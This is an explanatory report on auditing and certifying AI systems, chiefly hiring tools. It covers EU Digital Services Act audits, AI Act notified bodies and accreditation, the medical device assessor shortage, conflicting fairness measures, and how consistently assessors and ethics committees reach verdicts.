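Auditors can test some important claims about an AI system from its outputs alone. For example, an auditor can submit the same application to a hiring tool twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and compare the scores. If the scores differ, the tool is treating the two names differently, whatever the company says about its design. The auditor learns less if the scores match, because the tool might still react to other signs of gender, such as a women's college or a part-time job.

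Auditors can use training data to find where a bias comes from. For each client, pymetrics trained its model on the game results of at least 50 people the employer chose from those already doing the job. If a bank picked 50 traders and 45 of them were men, the model might learn to favor the way men play the games. An auditor who saw only the model's recommendations could find the gap between men and women but would have to guess the cause, and the company might then fix the wrong thing.

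Even complete access to the tool wouldn't show what happens to applicants afterwards. Recruiters might correct a biased ranking, or make a fair one worse by calling only the men on the list. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, follows candidates through several stages of recruitment for this reason. Such an audit needs both the employer and the vendor to cooperate, and few employers have much reason to do so.

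Some ethical claims don't depend on an auditor's access. Reading every line of code and every email would not establish that software should rank job applicants.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors a legal right to access. Under Article 37, every online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit each year. It must give the auditor access to all relevant data and to its premises, and answer the auditor's questions. The first reports came out in late 2024.

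These audits cover much more than AI, but several of the audited duties concern algorithms. A platform has to explain how its recommender systems rank content and offer at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling. It also has to assess the risks its service and algorithms pose to fundamental rights, minors and elections, among other things, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks.

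The independence rules are more specific than those for notified bodies in the AI Act. An auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit. Its fee can't depend on the result, and it can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. But the platform still picks the auditor. In the first round, Meta and Google chose the accounting firm EY, TikTok chose KPMG, X chose FTI Consulting and Wikipedia chose Holistic AI, a specialist in AI audits that had also audited hiring tools in New York.

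The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. The overall opinion is negative if the platform fails even one of the audited duties. A platform that left some figures out of a transparency report can get the same overall opinion as one that ignored a serious danger to children, so readers have to compare the platforms duty by duty.

Even that comparison is limited, because the law doesn't say how thorough a risk assessment must be and auditors must judge for themselves what is good enough. Each platform has only one auditor a year. If KPMG is more critical of TikTok than EY is of Instagram, readers can't tell from the published reports whether the auditor was stricter or the platform was worse. The Commission could find out by paying a second auditor to repeat part of an audit, as engineering colleges were used to do in Gujarat.

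A platform that gets anything less than a positive opinion has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or justify not following them. It must later publish the audit and its response, though it can remove confidential information. Employers in New York have no comparable duty to respond to a bad result.

The European Commission and the national regulator receive the complete reports and can use them in investigations. It is unclear how much difference this has made. The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million for X in December 2025, came from a case opened in December 2023, almost a year before the first audits appeared. The fine concerned misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles for researchers who wanted data. The Commission had announced preliminary findings on all three in July 2024, so it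 didn't need an auditor to discover them.

### How researchers audit whole systems

Researchers who design AI audits share no list of what an audit must cover, whereas Local Law 144 and the Digital Services Act at least provide one. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents on AI auditing and kept the 58 that examine how a model interacts with other software, its users or its surroundings. In a hiring tool, for example, the part that reads CVs might fail to recognise foreign degrees. Testing only the ranking model would miss this, because the model would never receive the degrees.

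At most two of the 58 works (fewer than 5%) refer to an established standard or certification. Together, the works assess 33 qualities, including technical performance (69%) and fairness (31%), and use more than 28 approaches. About two-thirds propose or outline an audit instead of applying an existing method. Nearly three-quarters use an internal approach, often because only insiders can access the data and the model.

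Some auditors also claim more than they tested. Davis and colleagues describe an audit of systems that classify melanoma, a skin cancer, in which the auditors measured only the models' performance. The results give little evidence about whether a doctor who uses such a system will make better decisions.

The 5% figure doesn't apply to AI audits in general. Davis and colleagues searched mainly academic databases in November 2024, before the AI Act had a harmonised standard. A commercial auditor that follows a standard for a paying client will rarely publish an academic paper about it. But people writing a future standard on fairness would most likely look for tested methods in the academic work, which so far contains many proposals and few methods that several teams have tried.

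### Effects on systems and people

There are a few signs that audit requirements change what companies do. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City because of Local Law 144, though it still used them elsewhere. It is unclear whether its applicants there are better off, because they now depend on human recruiters, who can also be biased and whose shortlisting rates nobody has to publish.

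HireVue announced in the same month as its audit that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. The audit may not have prompted the change, since the company said its own research had found that the facial data added little, and a privacy group had filed a complaint about the practice in 2019.

The clearest example of an outside audit benefiting people comes from the Netherlands. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch education agency DUO used an algorithm to help decide which students to check for misuse of a grant for those living away from their parents. As with Rotterdam's welfare-fraud system, journalists found the problem before outside investigators did. They reported in 2023 that students with a migration background were heavily overrepresented among those accused. An outside investigation confirmed in 2024 that the checks had disproportionately affected these students. The government apologised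 and set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. The investigators had a great advantage over most auditors because a public agency gave them its data after a scandal had begun.

Bommasani and colleagues give a rough idea of how many people better audits could help. If every group had been recommended at the rate of the most successful one for the positions with adverse impact, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have been recommended. These went to one vendor's clients over four years. Some of the applicants would still have failed the interview, and the researchers couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served employers as well.

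Nobody seems to have measured whether Local Law 144 reduced discrimination. Its supporters expected applicants to use the audits to avoid biased employers, but few probably do. Wright's students often gave up after clicking through 17 to 19 pages, and none of the reports they found explained the results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. The law could still work by embarrassing vendors into improving their tools. To test this, researchers would need shortlisting rates for the same kinds of jobs before and after July 2023, in New York and in cities without such a law, both from employers that published audits and from those that never did.

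The pymetrics records could have provided some of the earlier data for a before-and-after comparison of the law. They end in December 2022, about six months before it took effect, but the researchers' access to them expired at the end of 2025.

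## Whether European countries have enough competent assessors, supervised alike

A company that launches face-recognition software after December 2027 will need a certificate from a notified body, unless the missing standards are ready in time. It can choose a notified body in any EU country, and the certificate will be valid throughout the EU. The company therefore doesn't have to wait if its own country has too few notified bodies, but lax supervision of these bodies in any one country can affect people across the EU.

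### How an assessor becomes a notified body

The AI Act's rules on designating assessors have applied since August 2025, long before most providers need an assessment. If a testing laboratory in Lyon wanted to assess face-recognition software, it would go through these steps:

1. The laboratory applies to the notifying authority in its own country and states which types of AI system it wants to assess.
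2. It attaches an accreditation certificate if it has one. Otherwise it sends other documents to prove that it meets the Act's requirements.
3. The authority checks the laboratory's independence, competence and cybersecurity, among other things. A country can leave this work to its national accreditation body.
4. If the laboratory passes, the authority notifies the European Commission and the other member states.
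5. They have two weeks to object if the laboratory is accredited and two months if it isn't. If nobody objects, it can start work.

Article 30 allows the authority to notify only bodies that already satisfy Article 31, which contains the requirements on independence and staff (SpringLex, *Article 30 Notification procedure*, 2024, a reprint of the original rule). The authority has no discretion to notify a promising applicant that does not yet meet them.

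Accreditation is optional, although Jacobs and colleagues call it the preferred way for a notified body to prove its technical competence. They work for an accreditor, so they have an interest in this view, but the shorter objection period for accredited bodies also favours accreditation. Some governments seem to expect it. *Regulation* (2025), a page on Portugal's digital government portal, describes notified bodies as "nationally accredited". The page also states that suppliers assess all stand-alone software themselves, which is wrong for some biometric systems.

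### The codes in Annex XIV

A notified body can assess only the kinds of system its designation covers. The European Union's Digital Omnibus added Annex XIV to the AI Act, with 22 codes for specifying what a designation covers.

| Group | What the codes describe | Number of codes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIP | The product law that covers the system, such as the law on toys, lifts or medical devices | 11 |
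| AIB | The type of biometric system: remote identification, categorisation or emotion recognition | 3 |
| AIH | The technology, such as machine learning on text or images, generative AI or rule-based systems | 8 |

Authorities can combine the technology codes with the others. The laboratory in Lyon would apply for AIB 0201 (remote biometric identification) and AIH 0204 (systems that process images and video). A body that wants to assess the stroke-detection software would combine AIH 0204 with AIP 0111 (medical devices).

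No code covers hiring, education or credit, because providers assess those systems themselves. If the Commission extended the notified-body procedure to hiring tools, it would also have to add a code, and assessors would have to apply for it before they could assess those tools. The Commission can add codes through a delegated act, so this need not take long, but it would have to happen well before the new obligation started.

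The codes also don't show whether a body knows how to test for discrimination. A body could qualify for the structured data code through work on predicting when factory pumps will fail, without ever comparing how often men and women are shortlisted. AIH 0401 covers emerging technologies that no other code covers, including AI agents, so a body could qualify for it through work on agents and later receive an application involving an entirely different technology.

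### Product assessors and the January 2028 deadline

The obvious candidates for AI work are the notified bodies that already assess medical devices, toys and lifts. The Omnibus lets them reuse documents from their existing designations, and a body that works under several product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act. A new body can seek designation under both a product law and the AI Act through one application and one assessment. By default, the authority for the product law handles both steps, so an authority that specialises in medical devices or lifts may have to judge whether an applicant understands AI.

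The single application is available only if the product law provides for it. In comments on the draft, BSI (2026), a British certification group with a notified body in the Netherlands, objected that medical device law does not. Legislators kept the condition. Until they change medical device law, the bodies most likely to need the single application may not be able to use it.

Existing product assessors may also temporarily assess AI without designation under the AI Act. The authority that approved them must already have checked their independence, impartiality, integrity and staff competence. BSI sees no difficulty with the first three. But authorities checked whether its staff could assess medical devices, not AI, because the AI Act did not exist at the time. Under the final text, the earlier assessment counts as evidence of competence. This avoids a gap in the law, but an authority that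 did not check for AI skills is unlikely to have found evidence of them.

According to the Omnibus's preamble, the temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, and these bodies must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028. But AI in regulated products doesn't have to meet the Act's requirements until 2 August 2028, so manufacturers won't need an assessment while the power lasts, though some might want one early.

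A body that applies on the last day leaves its authority about six months to decide before manufacturers need certificates. The amended Article 43 sets the deadline for applying but doesn't state what happens if the authority is still deciding in August. Under the preamble's wording, the body would have lost its temporary power by then. A manufacturer whose usual assessor was still waiting for a decision would have to find another or delay its product.

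BSI wants authorities to treat an existing body's application as an extension of its current designation and check only the new AI skills. That seems sensible if they check those skills thoroughly, since rechecking the same impartiality policy would achieve little. BSI also opposed a fixed deadline for its own application but asked for fixed dates for the companies that would become its customers. Both positions suit its business, but its argument for fixed customers' dates is plausible, because a certifier has little reason to hire AI specialists if it can't tell when anyone will need them.

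### Counting the designated bodies

According to DATUREX's *Identification numbers and lists of notified bodies* (2024), the Commission gives each notified body a number and must keep a public list of those designated under the AI Act, with the activities each may carry out. That list is the official source for counting them by country.

Some countries, such as Germany, were slow to prepare to designate assessors. Germany's law implementing the AI Act cleared the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, only in July 2026, almost a year after the rules on notified bodies took effect. Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026), a reposted press release, reports that the association of the German TÜV companies welcomed the law and asked for the procedures for notifying assessors to be built up quickly.

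A national total would also be a poor measure of capacity. A country with five bodies designated only for lifts would have nobody to assess face recognition. And one company can have bodies in several countries. The *Member list on August 4th, 2026* (2026) from Team-NB, the European association of medical device notified bodies, shows DEKRA in both Germany and the Netherlands, and DNV in both Germany and Norway. If the two DEKRA bodies relied on the same few AI specialists, counting them separately would exaggerate how much work they could do.

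Unlike the AI Act, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of connected products, sets a target date for having enough notified bodies. Member states must strive for a sufficient number by 11 December 2026, to avoid bottlenecks, according to *CHAPTER IV*, a copy of the rules from the law firm Hannes Snellman. That is a year before most of the act's obligations apply to manufacturers.

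### What accreditors look for

An accreditor judges an assessor against an international standard, and the choice of standard determines which skills the accreditor examines. European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), the association of national accreditation bodies, recommends ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, for the AI Act's own notified-body procedure. EA reasons that the procedure covers a product's technical documentation as well as the company's quality management, and Jacobs and colleagues agree with this reasoning.

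For some products, such as certain radio equipment, EA recommends ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certifiers of management systems. It adds a requirement that auditors know enough about the product to make professional judgements about it. These recommendations aren't binding, so a national authority could use another standard.

| Standard | Who uses it | What it demands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Competent staff for each certification scheme, control of conflicts of interest, and a final decision by someone who did not carry out the evaluation |
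| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | A first audit in two stages, surveillance at least once a year and recertification every three years, by auditors who meet the certifier's own competence criteria |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | Everything in ISO/IEC 17021-1, plus knowledge of AI and rules on planning audits of companies that develop or use it |

None of these standards requires assessors to have a qualification in ethics or fundamental rights law. ISO/IEC 17065 is general enough to cover certifiers of windows and organic food. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, comes closest. Its auditors check companies against ISO/IEC 42001, which requires them to consider how their AI affects individuals and society, so the auditors need some ability to judge whether a company has done this properly. But a certifier can decide that an engineer with a short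 course in AI impacts has that ability.

The AI Act is only slightly more specific. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, Article 28 mentions expertise in supervising fundamental rights, where applicable, for staff of the notifying authority, which supervises the assessors. Article 31 requires the assessors, called notified bodies, to have technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant AI systems and data and the Act's requirements, but it doesn't mention expertise in fundamental rights.

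A strict authority could still insist on it, because the Act's requirements include managing risks to those rights. Suppose the laboratory in Lyon employs four machine-learning engineers and a contract lawyer. One authority might reasonably reject the application because nobody on the team has worked on discrimination, while another might reasonably accept it because the team has both technical and legal staff.

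The Commission could settle the matter in the guidelines planned in its Omnibus proposal, which will cover the competences of assessors and the procedure for designating them. For biometric systems, the guidelines could require at least one assessor who has measured error rates across ethnic groups and one who knows discrimination law. Jacobs and colleagues consider the existing requirements for assessors well suited to the AI Act, but they examined whether assessors could judge an AI system and its maker's quality management, and an assessor can do both well while knowing little about rights.

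### The shortage of medical device assessors

Europe has already had a serious shortage of notified bodies for medical devices. About 80 bodies certified these devices in the early 2010s. After the scandal over PIP's breast implants, experts from the Commission and other countries began joining national authorities' inspections of these bodies. Some bodies gave up the work or lost their designation, and fewer than 60 remained by the end of the decade.

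The Medical Devices Regulation then required every remaining body to seek approval again under stricter rules. Only 20 had succeeded by the time the regulation began to apply in May 2021. Brexit added to the shortage because British bodies could no longer certify devices for the EU.

In January 2023 the Commission set out the consequences in a proposal to extend the deadlines. There were 36 designated bodies by then. Manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications by October 2022, and the bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. A certificate typically took 13 to 18 months. Nearly 23,000 certificates under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024, about 17,000 of them between January and May of that year. At their current pace, the bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 new certificates by May 2024.

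Hospitals risked losing devices that nobody had found unsafe, so legislators postponed the deadline for most existing devices from May 2024 to December 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. They had already delayed the regulation itself by a year because of the pandemic. The shortage eased as the number of notified bodies grew to around 50 by 2025, but this was years after manufacturers first needed them.

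Laboratory tests, such as those for HIV or blood sugar, are an even closer precedent for hiring tools. Under the old law, manufacturers assessed most tests themselves, and notified bodies checked only about 8%. A new regulation, due to apply in May 2022, raised the share to roughly 80%. Seven months before that date, the EU had six designated bodies for these tests, in three countries. Legislators postponed the deadlines for most existing tests to between 2025 and 2027, and later to between 2027 and 2029. If the Commission required notified bodies for hiring, education and credit systems without first building capacity, it would probably have to postpone deadlines too.

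The AI Act as it stands should cause a smaller rush because it has a grace period for systems already on sale, whereas medical device companies had to replace certificates for products they had sold for years. Demand from biometrics companies should also fall once the standards are complete. Most of the pressure will fall on medical software such as the stroke detector, because the bodies that dealt with the backlog will also have to check the AI Act's requirements. The old device certificates expire in December 2027 and December 2028, and the AI requirements begin between those dates, in August 2028.

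### National schemes for AI

While they waited for the European system, several countries and certifiers set up arrangements of their own.

| Scheme | What it examines | What a company receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AESIA guide, Spain | Nothing; it explains the AI Act's assessment procedures to providers | Advice |
| LNE certification, France | How a company designs, develops, evaluates and maintains AI | A certificate for its processes |
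| Malta Digital Innovation Authority | A particular technology, after a review by an approved systems auditor | A certificate from a public authority |
| AIC4 criteria, Germany | A cloud service's controls for security, performance, data quality, explainability and bias, among others | An auditor's report |

The hiring company could use all four, but the four documents would be hard to compare. LNE, France's national testing laboratory, could certify that the company follows a good development process, without certifying the tool. Malta's authority, which began with blockchain software under a 2018 law, could certify the tool itself. An auditor using AIC4, a catalogue from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, could report on the company's controls for bias if it offers the tool as a cloud service. Spain would provide only instructions, but the company could use them directly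 for the internal assessment that the AI Act requires.

Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), developed its guide with companies and experts in a pilot programme. The guide works through two examples, a smart insulin pump and a biometric system that records attendance at work. It isn't binding, and AESIA plans to update it now that the Omnibus has changed the rules. The guide also cites the 2004 edition of the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000, which ISO and IEC replaced in 2020. National guidance can easily become outdated like this when each country has to maintain its own.

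Certifiers are also adding voluntary schemes. TÜV AUSTRIA's September press release *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026) advertises an independent certification, TRUSTIFAI, as already available to companies. In October, BSI launched schemes for high-risk biometrics, language model performance and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). These schemes may give certifiers some of the practice they lack, and give customers evidence before the AI Act's requirements apply.

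No other member state has to treat any of these results as proof of compliance with the AI Act. A Danish employer may find the French certificate convincing, but a Danish authority can still investigate the tool as if the certificate did not exist. By contrast, the holder of a certificate from a notified body can rely on it throughout the EU.

### How accreditors check one another

EU law allows each country only one national accreditation body, and an assessor normally has to use the one in its own country. This stops assessors from seeking out a lenient accreditor, but it also leaves assessors in a country with a weak accreditor poorly supervised, so the accreditors examine one another.

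EA organises these peer evaluations. A team from other countries' accreditors studies an accreditor's procedures and watches its staff assess laboratories and certifiers. The team reports to EA, which decides whether the accreditor may join or stay in its mutual recognition agreement. EA repeats the evaluation about every four years. If an accreditor passes, authorities elsewhere in the EU must treat its services as equivalent to those of their own accreditor. The catalogue page for CEN-CENELEC's technical report on AI assessment lists the mutual recognition agreement (EA-1/06) as a related document, so the people preparing AI assessments expect to rely on it.

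Peer evaluation works well for finding an accreditor that skips inspections or lets a client influence a decision. It is less useful for comparing how accreditors judge assessors' AI skills, since the visiting team may well watch the accreditor inspect a laboratory that tests concrete. The French and Polish accreditors could both pass and still disagree about whether the laboratory in Lyon needs an expert on discrimination. EA could reduce this risk by giving all accreditors the same fictitious application from an AI assessor and comparing their decisions.

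EA's peer evaluation doesn't cover the work of national authorities that designate notified bodies without using accreditation. For medical devices, the EU dealt with this gap by sending a joint team to inspect each applicant, usually one expert from the Commission and two from other member states. Under the AI Act, the Commission and other countries mostly see a notification after the national authority has decided, though the Commission can investigate later if it doubts a body's competence.

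Joint inspections made the supervision of medical device assessors stricter and more uniform, but they slowed designation when Europe urgently needed more assessors. A compromise for AI would be to send a joint team only to the first few applicants for each biometric code. National authorities could then use those cases as examples.

The AI Office's *MS nominations for Phase III AI Board Subgroups* asks each country to nominate a representative to a permanent group of notifying authorities, which will exchange experience on notified bodies. In the group, a strict authority can try to persuade a lenient one but cannot overrule it. In October 2026 the TÜV-Verband, the German association that had called for faster notification, proposed an EU product safety agency so that countries would apply and enforce product rules by the same standards. The association's members would benefit if stricter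 enforcement led to more testing, but they also have a legitimate complaint if competitors elsewhere face weaker supervision.

### National criteria and a European seal under the GDPR

Data protection law offers a way to move from national certificates to European ones. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company can voluntarily have its handling of personal data certified. A national data protection authority can approve the certification criteria for its own country. The European Data Protection Board, which includes all the national authorities, can instead approve criteria for the whole EU, and certificates based on those criteria carry the European Data Protection Seal.

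Luxembourg adopted the first national criteria, GDPR-CARPA, in May 2022. The Board approved the first European seal, Europrivacy, that October, more than four years after the GDPR began to apply. The Dutch scheme Brand Compliance has held both kinds of approval. The Board gave its opinion on the scheme's national criteria in 2023 and approved a version for use across Europe in December 2024.

The Board also comments on national criteria before an authority approves them, so even national schemes can't differ very much. But each country still supervises its own certifiers, so those that apply the same criteria under a European seal can have different supervisors. A country can have its data protection authority, its national accreditation body or both accredit certifiers. The accreditation body uses ISO/IEC 17065 and extra requirements from the data protection authority, and the Board reviews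 those requirements too.

A certificate for hiring tools could develop in the same way. France might approve criteria that compare shortlisting rates across all applicants, while Germany might approve criteria that compare them only across qualified applicants. Each certificate would have a clear meaning in its own country, and a European body could later adopt one test or require both. The AI Act gives no institution this job for voluntary ethics certificates. If legislators created a body to do it, they would also have to decide who sits on it. Data protection authorities have a common law to interpret. National equality bodies know most about discrimination at work, but they have no comparable board that can approve certification criteria.

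## Whether two assessors would reach the same verdict

Two assessors can examine the same hiring tool, make no mistakes and still disagree about whether it is fair. Suppose the tool screens 100 applicants in group A and 100 in group B, and the assessors know which applicants were qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 36 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 36 | 26 |
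| Unqualified applicants selected | 4 | 4 |
| Share of all applicants selected | 40% | 30% |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 72% | 72% |

One assessor divides group B's selection rate by group A's and gets an impact ratio of 0.75, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule, which requires at least 0.80. The other uses an equal-opportunity test, which compares selection rates among qualified applicants only. The tool passes this test because it selects 36 of 50 qualified applicants in group A (72.0%) and 26 of 36 in group B (72.2%).

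Neither assessor has enough data to be confident. Two more selections in group B would raise the impact ratio to exactly 0.80. The logarithm of the ratio has a standard error of √(1/30 − 1/100 + 1/40 − 1/100) ≈ 0.196. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.51 to 1.10. The results are therefore consistent with a tool that selects group B about half as often as group A, or one that slightly favours group B. At the same selection rates, the company would need about 3,500 applicants in each group for the whole interval to fall below 0.80.

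The equal-opportunity result is just as uncertain. The true gap in acceptance rates between qualified applicants in the two groups could be about 19 percentage points in either direction, so a third careful assessor could reasonably decline to give a verdict.

More data would reduce the uncertainty but might not end the disagreement. A perfect tool would select every qualified applicant and nobody else, which means 50 people from group A and 36 from group B. Its impact ratio would be 0.72, so it would fail the four-fifths rule by more than the imperfect tool does.

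### Why fairness measures conflict

The measures conflict here because the groups have different base rates (50% of group A is qualified, but only 36% of group B). Much of the mathematics on this problem grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, software used in American criminal justice to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that high-risk defendants of both races were about equally likely to reoffend. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) cites the case to show how audits of the same data can reach conflicting conclusions when the criteria aren't clear.

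Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right about the numbers. The argument rests on one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For the hiring tool, p is the share of applicants who are qualified. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of unqualified applicants the tool selects. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of selected applicants who are qualified, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of qualified applicants the tool rejects. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but p differs, FPR must also differ.

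Suppose the company adjusts the tool so that, in each group, it selects 72% of the qualified applicants, and 90% of those it selects are qualified. It must then select 8% of the unqualified applicants in group A but only 4.5% in group B. An unqualified applicant in group B could complain that an equally unqualified one in group A has a better chance of being selected.

In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the ratings were equally reliable for both groups and missed the same share of reoffenders in each, the equation implies that black defendants who did not reoffend would be about 1.6 times as likely to be rated high-risk as white defendants who did not reoffend.

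Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions:

1. Scores are calibrated within each group. Of the people who get a score of 0.7, for example, 70% are qualified.
2. Qualified people get the same average score in both groups.
3. Unqualified people get the same average score in both groups.

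A tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. If the scores are calibrated, they must add up to the number of qualified people, which is 50 in group A and 36 in group B. Suppose qualified people average 0.8 in both groups. In group A their scores add up to 40, which leaves 10 points for 50 unqualified people, or 0.20 each on average. In group B they add up to 28.8, which leaves 7.2 points for 64 unqualified people, or about 0.11 each, so the third condition fails.

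Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can approximately meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. They don't recommend one condition over the others.

Some pairs of tests are compatible in practice despite these results, because real tests usually allow some margin. If the hiring tool selected 27 qualified and 5 unqualified applicants from group B, its impact ratio would be 0.80, which passes the four-fifths rule. It would select 75% of qualified applicants in group B and 72% in group A, which passes an equal-opportunity test that allows a gap of five percentage points. Conflict is harder to avoid when the margins are narrower or the base rates differ more.

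The base rates may be wrong. Suppose managers had underrated ten qualified people in group B, and the tool selected none of them. It would then have found 26 of 46 qualified applicants, or 57%, and would fail the equal-opportunity test. An assessor who trusts the employer's records would pass the tool, while one who suspects the managers of bias might not.

### Other reasons for different verdicts

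Even if both assessors use the impact ratio, they still have to make other choices, any of which could change the verdict.

| Source of disagreement | One assessor | Another assessor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System boundary | Tests the ranking alone | Includes the recruiters, who can overrule it |
| Version | Tests the version on sale in March | Tests the version retrained in April |
| Data | Uses last year's applicants | Uses invented applications that differ only in the name |
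| Threshold | Passes a measured ratio of 0.80 | Passes the tool only if the whole 95% interval is above 0.80 |
| Severity | Treats missing complaint records as a minor fault and issues the certificate | Treats them as a major fault and refuses |
| Professional judgement | Accepts that recruiters oversee the tool because they can change its ranking | Finds that they almost never change it and rejects the claim |

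*One Model Many Scores* (2023) evaluated models with 28 combinations of reasonable-looking evaluation choices and found that fairness scores varied widely even for the same model. A company that assesses itself could try several methods and report the most flattering result. Two honest outside assessors could also pick different methods without knowing how much the choice affects the score.

Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes a similar problem among government testers. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same language model, Llama 3.1 405B. On school mathematics problems, the model first scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, compared with 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the United States'. The teams shared their code and found differences in how they extracted the model's answers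 and in the maximum length they allowed for them. After corrections, the score in Singapore's test rose to 96.2%.

On a reading test, the same model scored 73.3% when Britain tested it, 77.5% when Singapore did and 82.7% when the United States did. The scores differed mainly because the American team had put more work into its instructions to the model. If a standard had required 80%, only the United States would have passed it. This test measured ability and had agreed correct answers. Assessors of fairness can disagree for technical reasons like these and also about what a correct answer is.

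The threshold may also change between assessments. According to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind its selection standards, including the four-fifths rule. The Justice Department has also concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on liability for unequal outcomes are unconstitutional. The Civil Rights Act still lets people challenge a hiring practice because of its unequal effects, so assessors still have reason to calculate the ratio, but they may no longer agree on 0.80 as the threshold.

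### How to measure agreement

Brundage and colleagues define inter-rater reliability as the extent to which different auditors reach the same conclusions from the same evidence. The simplest measure is the share of cases they agree on, but this can be misleading when nearly every case passes.

Suppose two assessors each examine 100 AI systems, pass 90 of them and agree on 84.

| | Second assessor passes | Second assessor rejects |
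| --- | --- | --- |
| First assessor passes | 82 | 8 |
| First assessor rejects | 8 | 2 |

Agreement on 84% sounds good. But if each assessor had picked 90 systems to pass at random, they would still be expected to agree on 82: 81 that both passed (0.9 × 0.9) and 1 that both rejected (0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *CUAAudit* (2026), which compares AI models acting as auditors of other AI systems, gives the formula as observed agreement minus expected agreement, divided by one minus expected agreement:

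κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.02 / 0.18 ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The low value here reflects a real problem, because the assessors rejected 18 systems between them but both rejected only two of those. A company rejected by one assessor would have an 80% chance of passing with the other.

A low kappa doesn't always mean assessors are careless, though. If each had passed 50 systems and they had still agreed on 84, kappa would be 0.68. When almost all the systems are good, assessors have few chances to show they can recognise a bad one.

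Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, can handle more than two assessors and graded scores. It had the same problem in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026), where five AI ethics experts rated 37 requirements that a software tool had derived from the AI Act. Pairs of experts agreed 91% of the time on whether a requirement deserved a high score for correctness, but alpha was −0.13. Almost every score was 4 or 5 out of 5, and some experts habitually gave 5 where others gave 4. A certification scheme that published only one of these figures could make agreement between its assessors look very good or very poor, depending on which it chose.

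Neither figure shows whether the assessors were right. If all of them overlook the same bias, they will agree perfectly.

### What happens when ethics committees get the same application

Research ethics committees decide whether studies involving people may go ahead. They are a useful comparison because they have judged ethical questions for decades, and researchers have repeatedly given the same application to several of them. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* counted 61 papers that examined variation between committees. Several of these papers found that committees applied the same guidelines differently. *Consistency in decision making by research ethics committees* (Angell, Sutton and colleagues, 2006) found committees inconsistent.

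Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, sent the same application to 12 British committees without telling the members that they had done so. The proposed trial would compare two common ways of feeding premature babies around blood transfusions, and babies would take part unless their parents opted out. Nine committees eventually approved it, and three rejected it because they considered the opt-out consent invalid.

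*Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed this exercise and two others run by England's Health Research Authority. The last column below gives the chance that two committees picked at random from an exercise reached the same opinion.

| Proposed study | Committees | Opinions | Chance that two agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feeding premature babies | 12 | 9 approved, 3 rejected | 59% |
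| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 49% |
| Safer sleep boxes for newborns | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 61% |

The committees' reasons varied even more than their opinions. In the herbal medicine exercise, they raised 130 themes, but only eight of these came up in more than half of the committees. On average, 23% of the themes a committee raised were among those eight. The corresponding averages were 35% for the sleep boxes and 32% for the feeding trial. If AI assessors varied this much, a company could fix everything that one assessor criticised and then get a largely new list from the next.

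The Health Research Authority's two exercises probably exaggerate how much committees disagree. Committees knew they were taking part in an exercise and couldn't question the researchers, who might have resolved some of the concerns. In the feeding trial, discussion resolved many objections, including most of those about wording that might pressure parents. But only 27 of the 88 committees invited agreed to take part, so the results may not be typical.

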